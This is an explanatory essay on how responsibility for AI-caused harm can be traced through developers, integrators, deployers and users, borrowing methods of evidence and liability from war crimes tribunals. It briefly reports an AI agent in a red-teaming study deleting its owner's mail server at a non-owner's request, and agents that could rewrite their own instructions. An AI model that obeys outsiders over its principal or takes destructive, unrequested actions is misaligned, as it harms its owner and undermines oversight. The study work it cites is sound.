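# Linking harmful AI outcomes to the developers, deployers, users and systems responsible

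## Proving that harm occurred and proving who is responsible

Attributing AI harm means establishing which people or organisations are responsible for damage that an artificial intelligence (AI) system helped cause. The damage is often easy to show. In 2024 New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot that advised residents on the rules for running a business. It told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled, and anyone could save a copy of these answers. Who was legally responsible for them was much less clear. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) points out that nobody at City Hall had written code instructing the chatbot to give those answers.

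War crimes prosecutors separate proof that a crime happened from proof that connects the accused to it. The leaders they put on trial seldom killed anyone themselves, so a court that accepts every detail of a massacre may still acquit the accused minister or commander. The same separation is useful to anyone investigating an AI incident.

### Harm evidence and linkage evidence

In international criminal practice, crime-base evidence concerns the criminal acts, and linkage evidence concerns the accused person's connection to them. In *International Criminal Investigative Collection Planning, Collection Management and Evidence Review*, Brown and Wiley (2020) tie crime-base evidence to the physical elements of an offence: what happened, where and when, who the victims were, and which unit the direct perpetrators served in. They tie linkage evidence to the accused's state of mind and to the requirements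 of a mode of liability, which is a legally defined way of being responsible for a crime, such as committing it, ordering it, assisting it or failing as a superior to stop it. The *Berkeley Protocol*, the UN human rights office's (OHCHR) guide to investigating with open-source material, uses the same division.

In an AI investigation, the counterpart of crime-base evidence is harm evidence, meaning evidence that a harmful event happened and to whom. The term "linkage evidence" still applies, and means evidence that connects a particular person or organisation to a harmful event that others, or a machine, carried out.

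A case can have ample evidence of harm but almost none linking that harm to the accused. In January 2019, judges at the International Criminal Court dismissed the charges against Laurent Gbagbo, a former president of Côte d'Ivoire, and his co-accused, Charles Blé Goudé, who had spent roughly seven and five years in custody respectively. The prosecution had alleged that the two men belonged to an inner circle with a common plan and a shared intent, but the judges found too little evidence of any of these. More witnesses to the violence would not have solved this problem, because someone who saw a shooting can describe the gunmen and perhaps their uniforms but will rarely know what a president said to advisers.

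Brown and Wiley, who worked as analysts for international prosecutors, think the pattern is general. In their experience, prosecutors nearly always prove the crime base but often fail to prove linkage, partly because victims' testimony is easier to get and collecting it feels like progress. They would spend only about a tenth of an investigation's resources on the crime base when the suspects are senior. That figure is a rule of thumb and isn't based on a count of cases.

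Public records of AI incidents also tend to focus more on harm than on who is responsible. The public AI Incident Database covers alleged harms and near-harms in which an AI system "is implicated", according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. An entry can meet that definition without naming anyone responsible. But evidence of harm and evidence of responsibility can overlap. For example, a single server log may show both that files disappeared and which account deleted them.

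### The chain from developer to agent

Several organisations usually stand behind an AI system in use, and each controls and knows different things.

| Position | What it typically controls | What information it typically has |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: the organisation that trained the AI model | Training data and methods, built-in limits, terms of use | Its own test results; requests to the model, if it hosts the model itself |
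| Integrator: the organisation that built a product or agent on top of the model | Standing instructions, available tools, approval steps, logging | Design records, error reports, sometimes the agent's full activity |
| Deployer: the organisation that put the system to use in its own activities | The accounts, data and money within the agent's reach; staff rules and checks | Business records, access logs, complaints |
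| User: the person who gave the instructions in the case at hand | The wording of the request; whether to check the result | The conversation and whatever the screen showed |
| Agent: an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools with little human direction | The choice of steps within its permissions | The text and tool results in its working context |

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, often the deployer. An agent's trace is the recorded sequence of its inputs, outputs, tool calls and messages.

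In real cases, the positions in the table don't always correspond to separate companies. One company can hold several, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when agents from its own security test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Several companies can also share one position. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for AI agents, lists data collection, model training, fine-tuning, interface design and the software that connects a model to its tools as stages that different firms may carry out. The brief adds that deployers often bear an unfair share of the legal burden because they had less bargaining power when negotiating contracts. Contracts are therefore a poor guide to who had control. In addition, no one in the chain has complete information. Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of an incident may be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies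 and the makers of applications, and that a deployer may be unable to monitor what its users feed into a model.

Even a very good record can leave the question of fault open. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing AI agents that had email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual machines. One agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at the request of a non-owner, supposedly to protect the non-owner's secret. The researchers had the chat logs and knew every participant, but they still listed five parties who might be to blame and did not choose among them: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not set access controls, the developers of the agent framework who gave it unrestricted command access, and the company whose training produced a model susceptible to this kind of escalation. Choosing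 among them requires a view of what each should have done, as well as a record of what each did.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Proving who is responsible is hard partly because "responsible" has several meanings. Someone is causally responsible for a harm if their act or omission helped cause it. They are morally responsible if others may fairly blame them or demand that they account for it, and legally responsible if a court or regulator can impose consequences on them under a rule.

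Causing harm, being to blame for it and being legally liable for it are different things, even in ordinary cases. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, without any negligence, runs over a child. The driver caused the death but is not to blame for it, and whether the driver owes compensation depends on local law. An employer may have to pay for an employee's carelessness even if the employer did nothing wrong. An AI agent can also cause harm, but it cannot be a defendant in England. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports the view of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, that AI has no legal personality in English law, although people and businesses can be liable for harm linked to its use.

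The proof required depends on the form of legal responsibility. In a civil claim, the injured party seeks compensation and must usually prove the case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true. For negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which courts usually reserve for abnormally dangerous activities, the claimant need not show any lack of care.

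In regulatory enforcement, a public authority can fine a company for breaching a duty or order it to change its conduct. The breach may have little to do with who caused the damage. For example, California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and a developer that does not report in time breaks that rule regardless of who was at fault for the incident. The standard of proof varies between regimes and is often the civil standard.

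To convict a person or company of a crime, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which means that no reasonable explanation consistent with innocence remains. At a war crimes tribunal, this standard applies to every element of the crime and every requirement of the mode of liability. The same evidence can therefore be enough to obtain compensation but not a conviction.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

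Philosophers noticed these difficulties well before AI agents existed. Thompson's 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* introduced the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The usual answers were to blame whoever was at the top or to blame the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought that both distorted the idea of responsibility, and that it was better to ask what each official had caused and willed.

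AI agents increase the number of systems that can contribute to a harmful outcome. In Farrar's article, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a person who gives a task to one agent, which divides it among thousands of subagents, leaving a chain of decisions that no human can easily reconstruct.

The responsibility gap is a stronger claim than the problem of many hands. Where there are many hands, some people are responsible but hard to identify, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody is responsible. Matthias made the case in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starting from the premise that people are responsible only for what they can control and know enough about. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible while it runs as the operating manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. A machine that learns in use disrupts this arrangement.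 For example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower might strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, leading to an expensive missed meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters since installation.

The argument is now slightly out of date, because the models behind current agents generally do not change their parameters while in use. But the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could rewrite their own instruction files, which makes agents unpredictable in much the same way. A person had to give them that ability.

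Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, took the argument further by imagining an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers trying to surrender. Sparrow argues that the programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer of the risk, or if the aircraft's choice grew out of its own experience, just as parents are not responsible for what their children do after leaving their care. The officer who launched the aircraft took a risk, as officers do when they fire artillery, but holding the officer responsible becomes less fair the more the weapon itself chooses its targets. The machine can cause the deaths, but punishing it makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war.

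Under this reasoning, programmers who were negligent are still responsible. An investigator can therefore conclude that there is a responsibility gap only after looking for negligence and finding none. In the mail-server case, at least one human decision needed examining first, the decision to grant unrestricted command access.

Kiener denies that there is a responsibility gap. On this view, a person is morally answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they at least partly caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. For example, an engineer, Carol, writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up on a clear road, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for one. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes only because the software's mistake and the poor grip coincide. Carol and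 Dan must both answer to the victims, and neither can use the other's part in the crash as an excuse. AI harms would then involve an abundance of responsible people, and the difficulty would be dealing with them all in practice.

The reply works partly because it uses a weaker idea of responsibility. Answering, in this sense, means giving one's reasons, and sometimes only an acknowledgement or an apology. A person who took due care can still avoid blame and legal redress. Sparrow was looking for somebody who could justly be punished, and Carol and Dan do not obviously qualify. An investigator can still use the weaker idea to identify who owes an explanation before anyone has decided whether they were at fault.

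The law itself may have gaps. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, considers situations where "no natural or legal person is liable" for harm from an AI system (quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*).

### An invented case: the hospital invoice

In this hypothetical case, a hospital uses AI purchasing agents to handle its suppliers' invoices. A software firm built the agents on a model that another company had trained. A hospital employee tells the agents to "clear the backlog". The backlog includes a forged invoice for $400,000, which the agents pay.

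The company that trained the model is the developer, the software firm is the integrator, and the employee is the user. The hospital is both the deployer and the agents' principal.

### Why tribunals are a useful comparison

War crimes are usually committed by organisations, and the people who direct them may be far from the scene. Brown and Wiley therefore recommend that investigators spend most of their effort on how the organisation worked: its structure, its communications, and who could give orders to or discipline whom. Under rules on superior responsibility, tribunals can also hold leaders responsible for failing to control their subordinates. When a company's AI agents do damage, similar questions arise about permissions, warnings and the power to shut a system down.

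The parties who may be responsible for a harm tend to hold the records of it. IIIM, the UN body that gathers evidence of crimes in Syria, based its report on detention partly on Syrian government documents, as it describes in *The Mechanism's Mandate and Methodologies Related to the Preparation of Analytical Products* (2024). Its staff examined where the documents had come from, compared stamps, authors and addressees, and looked for cross-references between documents that different groups had seized. They were wary of insiders, who may implicate others to distance themselves from the crimes, and used interview records from possible accomplices only to corroborate other evidence. AI investigators have good reason to be just as cautious when they depend on a developer's logs and on its engineers' account of what the customer did wrong.

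Tribunals try people for grave crimes that their human subordinates committed, whereas an AI agent is not a legal person and many AI incidents are accidents. Many of these incidents will also lead to a civil claim or a regulator's decision, which usually requires less than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

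## How war crimes tribunals connect leaders and suppliers to crimes others carried out

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces took the town of Srebrenica, and within about nine days they had executed thousands of captured Bosnian Muslim men and boys. More than 7,000 people disappeared. When the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, tried General Radislav Krstić, survivors, mass graves and aerial photographs left little doubt that the executions had happened. Krstić's own part was much harder to establish. He was a senior officer of the Drina Corps, the army formation responsible for the area, but special police, irregular fighters and units under the army's Main Staff had been there too. The judges heard more than 110 witnesses over 98 days, saw about 1,000 exhibits, and pieced these together into what their judgment calls a "mosaic of evidence".

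### From the organisation to the accused

Investigators usually begin with the structure of the organisation. The Drina Corps had a commander, a staff and brigades that each had their own territory, so an investigator who knew where something had happened could work out which brigade should have reported it and to whom.

The next step is to establish who held which post on which day. Krstić was the corps's chief of staff and then its commander. The trial judges found that he took command on 13 July, but the defence said he did so about a week later, when most of the victims were already dead. A similar problem could arise with the hospital whose agents paid a forged invoice, because a current staff list might not show who could change the agents' payment limit that week.

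Investigators then trace orders down the chain of command and reports back up it. On 13 July General Milan Gvero of the Main Staff ordered the corps and several brigades to find, block, disarm and capture men from a column escaping from Srebrenica. General Živanović of the corps issued much the same order that afternoon. Early that morning, corps headquarters had received an intelligence report from a brigade describing men from the column surrendering. The judges concluded that the corps command knew from 12 July that Serb forces were taking prisoners in its area.

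But taking prisoners is not a crime, and military experts for both sides agreed that the column, about a third of which consisted of soldiers, was a legitimate target. The last step is therefore to tie the accused to particular crimes, and the judges were strict about this. Soldiers in green camouflage had committed crimes at Potočari, where the refugees had gathered. Drina Corps troops usually wore that uniform, but the judges would not attribute the crimes to the corps on that basis because others may have worn it too. Serb soldiers at Potočari also told the captured men that they were screening them for war criminals, took away their identity papers and later burned the papers. The burning made it plain that the screening story was false. The judges found that corps personnel at the scene knew this was not proper screening, but could not find that any of them were still there when the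 papers were burned.

### Documents and insiders in the Syrian cases

The Commission for International Justice and Accountability (CIJA) is a non-profit organisation that collects evidence for prosecutors, with an emphasis on linkage, meaning evidence that connects suspects to crimes others carried out. CIJA's *Syrian Regime* lists over 1.2 million internal documents from the former Syrian government and interviews with more than 3,070 witnesses. CIJA's figures for 31 March 2024 are almost 1.2 million pages and over 5,500 witnesses, which also cover the armed group Islamic State. The archive probably holds about 1.2 million pages rather than 1.2 million documents, since a document often has several pages.

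Internal documents can prove who sent an instruction and which offices received it, without relying on anyone's memory. William Wiley, CIJA's executive director, told Canadian legislators, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the Syrian regime's documents make it relatively straightforward to link its leaders to the people who physically committed the crimes. Islamic State cases are harder because CIJA depends more on sensitive sources and captured phones and computers, which are difficult to turn into admissible evidence.

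Defendants can answer that a document is a forgery, that someone altered it after it left the office, or that its vague wording meant something lawful. The Koblenz Higher Regional Court's *Judgment* (2021) on Eyad al-Gharib, a former sergeant major in Syrian intelligence, shows how judges deal with such doubts. CIJA had supplied papers from the Central Crisis Management Cell, a committee of ministers and intelligence chiefs that coordinated the crackdown on protests in 2011. A local CIJA employee had taken some of them from a government building in Idlib after the regime's staff left, and CIJA had scanned and barcoded them so that their origin stayed traceable. The judges accepted them as authentic. The papers fitted what was known of the Syrian hierarchy, and their dates matched the escalation that witnesses described. They were also fragmentary, coded and available only as forwarded circulars,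 which the judges thought unlikely in a forgery made to serve somebody's interests. (A careful forger could imitate that, so the first two reasons seem stronger.)

Insider witnesses can explain what documents leave out, such as how the organisation worked in practice and what its euphemisms meant. A former regime employee testified that "take the necessary steps" was a coded order to use force. Defence lawyers accuse insiders of shifting blame, seeking favours such as asylum, or describing matters above their rank. Judges therefore look for details that someone else can confirm.

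Al-Gharib was far from the top of the chain of command. In September or October 2011, his unit, Sub-branch 40, helped break up a peaceful demonstration in Douma. He did not shoot, and the judges could not establish that he beat anyone. But he helped chase and arrest demonstrators, and he escorted the buses that took them to Branch 251, an intelligence prison in Damascus where guards tortured detainees. He knew about the torture because he had worked at the branch since 2010 and had heard prisoners' screams, which by his own account carried as far as the cafeteria.

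The judges sentenced al-Gharib to four and a half years for aiding a crime against humanity, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the conviction in 2022. He was convicted of one act of aiding that affected 30 people, although CIJA describes it as 30 counts. The figure of 30 was an estimate in his favour. He had spoken of "buses", which meant at least two, and a former guard said the smaller ones held 15 to 20 people. The judges refused to hold him responsible for other crimes at the branch because nobody had shown that he gave any concrete help with them.

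CIJA calls its evidence instrumental in the conviction, and it did help to prove that the state was systematically attacking its civilians. But a million pages about an organisation may contain very little about what one junior member did on one day, and the evidence linking al-Gharib to the attacks came mostly from him. He had described his career to German asylum officials and the Douma operation to police who were interviewing him as a witness, and the judges acknowledged that the conviction rested decisively on his own statements. In May 2019 an investigating judge had ruled the police statement inadmissible and released him for lack of strong suspicion, but a higher court partly reversed that ruling.

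### Patterns of conduct, and the Gbagbo acquittal

Judges can use a pattern of conduct to infer what happened to individual victims. The Koblenz judges did not know the names of the 30 demonstrators or how guards had treated each of them. They inferred that all 30 had been tortured, because guards routinely beat new arrivals and had no reason to make exceptions for people detained in mass arrests. They did not infer that any of the 30 had died or been sexually assaulted, because those things happened at the branch but not to everyone.

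The usual attack on pattern evidence is that something else could have produced the same pattern. Similar killings in several places may come from a central plan, or from local commanders who hated the same people. The case against Gbagbo and Blé Goudé had this problem. The violence in Côte d'Ivoire after the 2010 election had thousands of victims, but the judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC) held that the alleged patterns did not prove a policy of attacking civilians. They also held that the prosecution had not shown that the two men's speeches amounted to ordering or inducing crimes.

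The judges stopped the trial before the defence had presented any evidence, and the acquittals became final in 2021 (Associated Press, 2021). Courthouse News reported that on appeal Judge Eboe-Osuji called the prosecution's evidence "exceptionally weak", and that critics had faulted the case for relying on hearsay and second-hand reports by campaign groups.

Two of the five appeal judges thought that serious errors had affected the acquittal and would have ordered a new trial (ICC, 2021). Amnesty International researcher Michèle Eken, quoted in JURIST's *ICC confirms acquittal of former Ivory Coast president and minister* (2021), said that the court had "held no one responsible" for atrocity crimes in that period.

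### The Srebrenica intercepts

Intercepted communications can prove what someone knew or ordered at a particular minute. They matter most when the participants would never have put what they said in writing. In the Krstić trial, the intercepts came from the accused's enemy, the Bosnian army, whose operators had listened to Serb radio traffic from stations in the hills.

The original tapes no longer existed. According to IWPR's *General Krstic Trial* (2000), former operators explained that cassettes were scarce, so they wrote each conversation down and recorded over the tape. Only handwritten notebooks and typed transcripts remained, and the prosecution had to show that these were accurate.

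The prosecution first called the people who had written the notebooks of intercepted conversations. Seven former members of the army's surveillance service and a security centre in Tuzla testified in one week. In an ICTY transcript, one operator identifies an original notebook and says where he used it. The defence objected to the notebooks and questioned whether operators could recognise speakers who had not given their names. The prosecutor, Mark Harmon, replied that the Bosnian army had made the notebooks to plan its operations, when lives depended on their accuracy, and not for a future court. The judges admitted them, IWPR reported. Harmon's point is a good argument against deliberate invention, but an operator who wants to be accurate can still mishear a name.

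Comparing notebooks from different stations helps catch mishearing, because one operator's error is unlikely to appear in another's notebook. The Leiden Guidelines' *D. Intercepts* explains that operators at different sites had sometimes recorded the same conversation independently, and that judges in Krstić and a later Srebrenica trial treated this as support for the intercepts' reliability.

The judges could also compare the notebooks with evidence independent of the listeners. In one intercept from 13 July, a speaker indicated that Serb forces had captured about 6,000 men by 17:30. Witnesses estimated that 1,000 to 4,000 prisoners were in a meadow at Sandići that day and 1,500 to 3,000 were on a football field at Nova Kasaba. These estimates add up to 2,500 to 7,000, so the figure of 6,000 is plausible, though they do not confirm it exactly. Intercepted conversations about the column's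 movements also matched the brigades' own combat reports.

An authentic intercept may not show whether the accused was speaking. In a conversation at 20:35 on 13 July, a general told Major Dragan Obrenović, chief of staff of the Zvornik Brigade, not to "let anything through", but the judgment does not identify the general. The prosecution also had a recording of what it said was Krstić giving the order "Kill them all!", but Peter French, a British voice expert, could not say conclusively that the voice was Krstić's (IWPR, *Srebrenica Trial*, 2012). An investigator of an AI incident may have the same problem when an authentic log shows an instruction from a shared account, because any of the account's users could have sent it.

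Defendants also argue that the intercepts were obtained illegally. The ICTY did not exclude wartime intercepts for that reason alone. According to an ICTY summary, the judges considered that eavesdropping on an enemy during a war did not damage the integrity of the trial. Investigators in peacetime should not expect the same latitude.

### Expert analysis of command structures

A military analyst can explain what an organisation's rules required, how reports travelled and which unit a document came from. The defence will look for places where the analyst has guessed, or has inferred how the organisation worked in practice from how it was supposed to work.

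In Krstić, the prosecution's analyst, Richard Butler, used equipment inventories to argue that some of the soldiers and vehicles in a journalist's video belonged to Drina Corps units. The video showed them along the road where Serb forces captured most of the prisoners. Butler later gave the defence some help by telling the court that further investigation had shown the soldiers in one photograph to be police. The two sides also agreed that a tank he had attributed to the army belonged to the police. The judges found this part of his evidence too unreliable to place those units on the road, but they still used his estimate of when the captures began.

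### Ordering, joint criminal enterprise and co-perpetration

The evidence investigators need depends on the mode of liability. The law scholar Jens Ohlin calls these modes "linking principles" in *Second-Order Linking Principles* (2012). Besides superior responsibility, four modes matter most here.

Ordering means that someone with authority instructs another person to commit a crime, intending it or aware of a substantial likelihood that it will follow. The authority can be informal, and the order need not be written. At Douma, Hafez Makhlouf, the head of Sub-branch 40, told the security forces, "If you love the President, you'll shoot these traitors", and then opened fire himself. Testimony from a witness who heard him say this would be strong evidence of ordering.

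Under the doctrine of joint criminal enterprise, a tribunal can convict people who gave no orders. The ICTY's appeal judges set out the doctrine in the Tadić case in 1999. The basic form applies when several people share a plan that involves a crime, and the accused intends the crime and contributes to the plan. Later rulings required the contribution to be significant. A second form covers organised systems of ill-treatment, such as prison camps. The third, extended form covers crimes outside the plan, if they were a foreseeable consequence and the accused willingly took that risk. Someone who joins a plan to expel villagers by force could then be guilty of a murder that another member commits during the expulsion.

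Leaders seldom make plans with the people who do the killing, and judges disagreed about whether liability required an agreement between them. In the case of Radoslav Brđanin, a Bosnian Serb politician, the trial judges required one because he and the physical perpetrators could have supported the same strategy but formed their criminal intentions independently. The appeal judges rejected this requirement in 2007. They held that it was enough for a member of the joint criminal enterprise to have used the perpetrators to carry out the crime, for example by ordering or encouraging them.

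Critics say joint criminal enterprise amounts to guilt by association, because if the plan is as broad as removing an ethnic group from a region, much of a government and its army could belong to the enterprise. The appeal judges in Brđanin replied that membership is never enough. The prosecution must prove the plan, the accused's significant contribution and the required state of mind, all beyond reasonable doubt. This reply works well for the basic form, where the accused must have intended the crime, but less well for the extended form, where a court can convict someone of a crime they only foresaw. Cambodia's war crimes tribunal declined to apply the extended form in 2010 because its judges did not find it in the customary law of the 1970s.

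The International Criminal Court (ICC) mostly uses co-perpetration. Its judges have required a common plan and an essential contribution from each co-perpetrator, meaning that any of them could have prevented the crime by withholding their part. This is harder to prove than a significant contribution. To reach leaders who work through separate organisations, the judges combined co-perpetration with committing a crime through other people. Ohlin objects that courts cannot combine modes of liability at will and must justify holding one leader responsible for what another leader's organisation did.

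### Aiding and abetting, and the Zyklon B trial

Under ICTY law, someone aids and abets another person's crime if their help has a substantial effect on the crime and they know that it assists. They need not share the perpetrator's intent. In 2001 the trial judges convicted Krstić of genocide as a member of a joint criminal enterprise and sentenced him to 46 years in prison. In 2004 the appeal judges found that he knew that some Main Staff officers intended genocide and had allowed them to use his corps's resources, but that the evidence did not prove he shared their intent. They convicted him of aiding and abetting genocide instead and reduced the sentence to 35 years.

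Suppliers are the clearest example of people who may help a crime without caring whether it happens. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, who owned the pest-control firm Tesch & Stabenow; his deputy, Karl Weinbacher; and the firm's senior technician, Joachim Drosihn. The firm arranged supplies of Zyklon B, a poison gas used to kill lice, which the SS also used to murder people at Auschwitz. According to *The Zyklon B Case*, the UN War Crimes Commission's report of the trial, the judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told it to be sure that the gas had killed Allied nationals, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew it would be used to kill people.

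The dispute was mainly about what the accused knew. A former bookkeeper, Emil Sehm, testified that he had seen a travel report in which Tesch proposed killing people with the gas and undertook to train SS men. Sehm had made a note of it but burned it the next day on a friend's advice. One stenographer remembered reading that the gas could kill people as well as vermin, and another testified that Tesch had told her in 1942 that it was being used to kill people. Tesch denied all of it. None of the witnesses could produce the report, and Sehm had discussed the events with the friend and his wife between their appearances in court, which the judge advocate called "undoubtedly unfortunate".

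The prosecution had no direct evidence that Weinbacher knew the gas was being used to kill people, so it relied on his position. He ran the firm during Tesch's absences, about 200 days a year, and all incoming orders passed through his hands, according to Tesch's statement in The National Archives. He also earned a commission on profits, which gave him a reason to watch the sales figures. By early 1944, nearly two tons of gas a month were going to Auschwitz. Weinbacher's lawyer made the serious objection that killing people took so little gas compared with killing insects that the extra would not have stood out. The court nevertheless convicted both men, and they were hanged.

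The court acquitted Drosihn. He had visited concentration camps and, by his own account, had told Tesch that he had seen things there contrary to human dignity. He denied teaching SS men, although a panel from the memorial at one of the camps, Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme (2017), states that he gave courses for them. But he had no part in sales. The judge advocate advised that if Drosihn could neither influence the deliveries nor prevent them, no amount of knowledge could make him guilty. The court gave no reasons for its verdicts, so this advice is the best available explanation for the acquittal. In a company that supplies an AI model, the corresponding evidence would concern who could refuse or cut off a customer, as well as who had read the abuse reports.

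### The dispute over specific direction

Tesch's lawyer had argued that supplying a material with legitimate uses was no war crime. A version of that argument succeeded in 2013. Momčilo Perišić, chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, had sent weapons, ammunition and officers to the Bosnian Serb army, and the ICTY's trial judges had sentenced him to 27 years in prison for aiding and abetting its crimes. The appeal judges acquitted him, holding that the prosecution must prove that the help was specifically directed towards the crimes, at least when the helper was far from them. The Bosnian Serb army was fighting a war as well as committing atrocities, so his help might have been directed at the war.

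Seven months later the Special Court for Sierra Leone reached the opposite conclusion about Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, who had supplied rebels in Sierra Leone. Its appeal judges held that specific direction was not required. It was enough that the accused's help had a substantial effect on the crimes and that he knew it was assisting them. The judges upheld Taylor's 50-year sentence. In January 2014 a differently composed bench of ICTY appeal judges took the same view in the Šainović case and rejected the Perišić ruling outright, though Perišić's acquittal stood. The issue mattered to the case against Vladimir Lazarević, a general whose troops had helped to expel Kosovo Albanians.

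Defenders of the specific direction requirement worry that without it, any government that arms an ally would be guilty once it learned that some of the ally's soldiers were committing crimes. Opponents reply that the existing test already excludes trivial or unknowing help, and that requiring specific direction protects the suppliers who know most and keep their distance. The opponents' argument seems stronger when the supplier has good information about a particular customer and can stop supplying them. It is weaker for goods that pass through several intermediaries. Ohlin points out that if A helps B, and B helps C, A is not automatically an accomplice to C's crime. The prosecution must show that A's help to B also helped C in some way.

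The later rulings did not settle whether knowledge is enough at the ICC, because its statute makes a person liable for aiding a crime only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Lawyers disagree about whether knowing about the crime can meet this requirement. If it cannot, a supplier in Tesch's position could admit knowing about the crime but argue that their purpose was to make money.

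## What must be proved to hold a superior responsible

Superior responsibility holds leaders liable when they control subordinates, know or should know of their crimes, and fail to prevent or punish them. The leading authority is the Čelebići case, which concerned a prison camp in central Bosnia where guards killed and tortured Bosnian Serb detainees in 1992. The ICTY convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp in practice, regardless of his formal title. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had considerable influence in the area but did not control the guards.

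International Criminal Law Services' *Modes of Liability*, a training manual for courts in the former Yugoslavia, lists three elements: a relationship of superior and subordinate, knowledge, and a failure to take necessary and reasonable measures. All three apply only if a subordinate committed a crime. The superior need not have ordered the crime, helped with it or wanted it. If the evidence does show an order, judges should convict the superior of ordering the crime and treat rank as a reason for a heavier sentence.

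### A crime by subordinates

The prosecution has to prove the subordinates' crime beyond reasonable doubt, as it would if they were on trial. It does not have to name them. Identifying their unit or group can be enough, and the superior need not have known who they were. The subordinates' crime can also consist of planning or assisting a crime that others carried out.

To hold a superior responsible, a court must find that a subordinate was criminally responsible. Proof that victims suffered in a place the accused commanded is not enough. Naser Orić led Bosnian Muslim forces in Srebrenica, where Serb detainees were beaten and killed at the police station. In 2008 the ICTY's appeal judges overturned his convictions, partly because the trial judges had not established that the one culpable subordinate they identified was criminally responsible.

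### Effective control

The Čelebići appeal judges defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish the crime. A title helps to prove it, and judges may presume that someone with formal authority had effective control until evidence suggests otherwise. Vidoje Blagojević formally commanded a Bosnian Serb brigade, but the ICTY found that he lacked effective control over the perpetrators because they were acting under security officers of the army's Main Staff.

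Judges look for evidence that the accused actually controlled the subordinates. They ask who appointed, paid and disciplined them, and above all whether they obeyed the accused's orders. A signature on an order is weak evidence if the accused was only formalising somebody else's decision. It is also evidence of control if the subordinates were better disciplined when the accused was present. More than one superior can have effective control at the same time, so it is no defence that another superior also had it.

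Two cases about the same group of foreign fighters, the El Mujahedin detachment, show that effective control depends on the details of the relationship. In 2008, trial judges found that Rasim Delić, who commanded the Bosnian army, had effective control over the detachment for some of its conduct. The detachment generally complied with the army's orders, followed its reporting procedures and took in army soldiers, and the army promoted the detachment's members and eventually disbanded it. Enver Hadžihasanović, a senior officer in the same army, had fought alongside the detachment in 1993. The appeal judges reversed his convictions for crimes it committed that autumn because it had remained largely independent. The trial judges had also relied on the absence of any other authority over the fighters, but the appeal judges said that nobody can prove effective control "by process of elimination".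 By the same reasoning, if an AI agent does damage and only one company seems to have been involved, the absence of other candidates would not prove that the company controlled the agent.

To hold someone responsible as a superior, judges must find that he controlled the people who committed the crime, even if he knew about it. The Case Matrix Network, a non-profit legal research group, publishes digests of tribunals' findings, sorted by type of evidence. In one finding, judges inferred from an order that Slobodan Praljak, a Bosnian Croat general, knew that military police had stolen property in the town of Prozor. Nobody had punished the thieves, but the judges could not hold him responsible as a superior because they could not establish that he controlled the military police there at the time.

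### Knowledge, and why negligence is not enough

A prosecutor at the ICTY or at the ICTR, the UN tribunal for Rwanda, could prove either that the superior actually knew of the crime or that the superior "had reason to know". The second is a form of constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to someone because the information available should have alerted them. Under the Čelebići test, the superior must have had information that indicated a risk of such crimes and a need for further inquiry. The information can be general, and the superior need not have read it.

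In 2004, the appeal judges in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat officer, corrected the trial judges' interpretation of "reason to know" and held that criminal negligence is not a basis for superior responsibility. The duty to act covers crimes that superiors know of or have reason to know of, so it begins only once some warning has reached them. A commander who leaves an alarming report unopened has reason to know, but one who carelessly never arranged to receive reports is not responsible under this test unless they stayed ignorant on purpose.

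The strongest evidence of knowledge in the digests tends to be something the accused saw, heard or said. Orić asked a detainee why he was bleeding. Milorad Krnojelac, who ran a prison camp, saw one beating and heard about others from a detainee, and the judges added that the prisoners' difficulty in walking must have been obvious to everyone. Radoslav Brđanin spoke publicly against looting. The digests also list remedial action as evidence of knowledge, so an inquiry that superiors set up to protect themselves may help prove they knew.

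Suspicious deaths, blood stains and bullet holes can put a superior on notice, as can a protest from an outsider or information that subordinates are violent or abuse drink or drugs. Judges also consider how many crimes there were, how widespread and similar they were, and where the superior was at the time. The Case Matrix Network quotes several rulings that require more evidence when the superior was far from the crimes or held only informal authority, because a formal chain of command usually has a reporting system.

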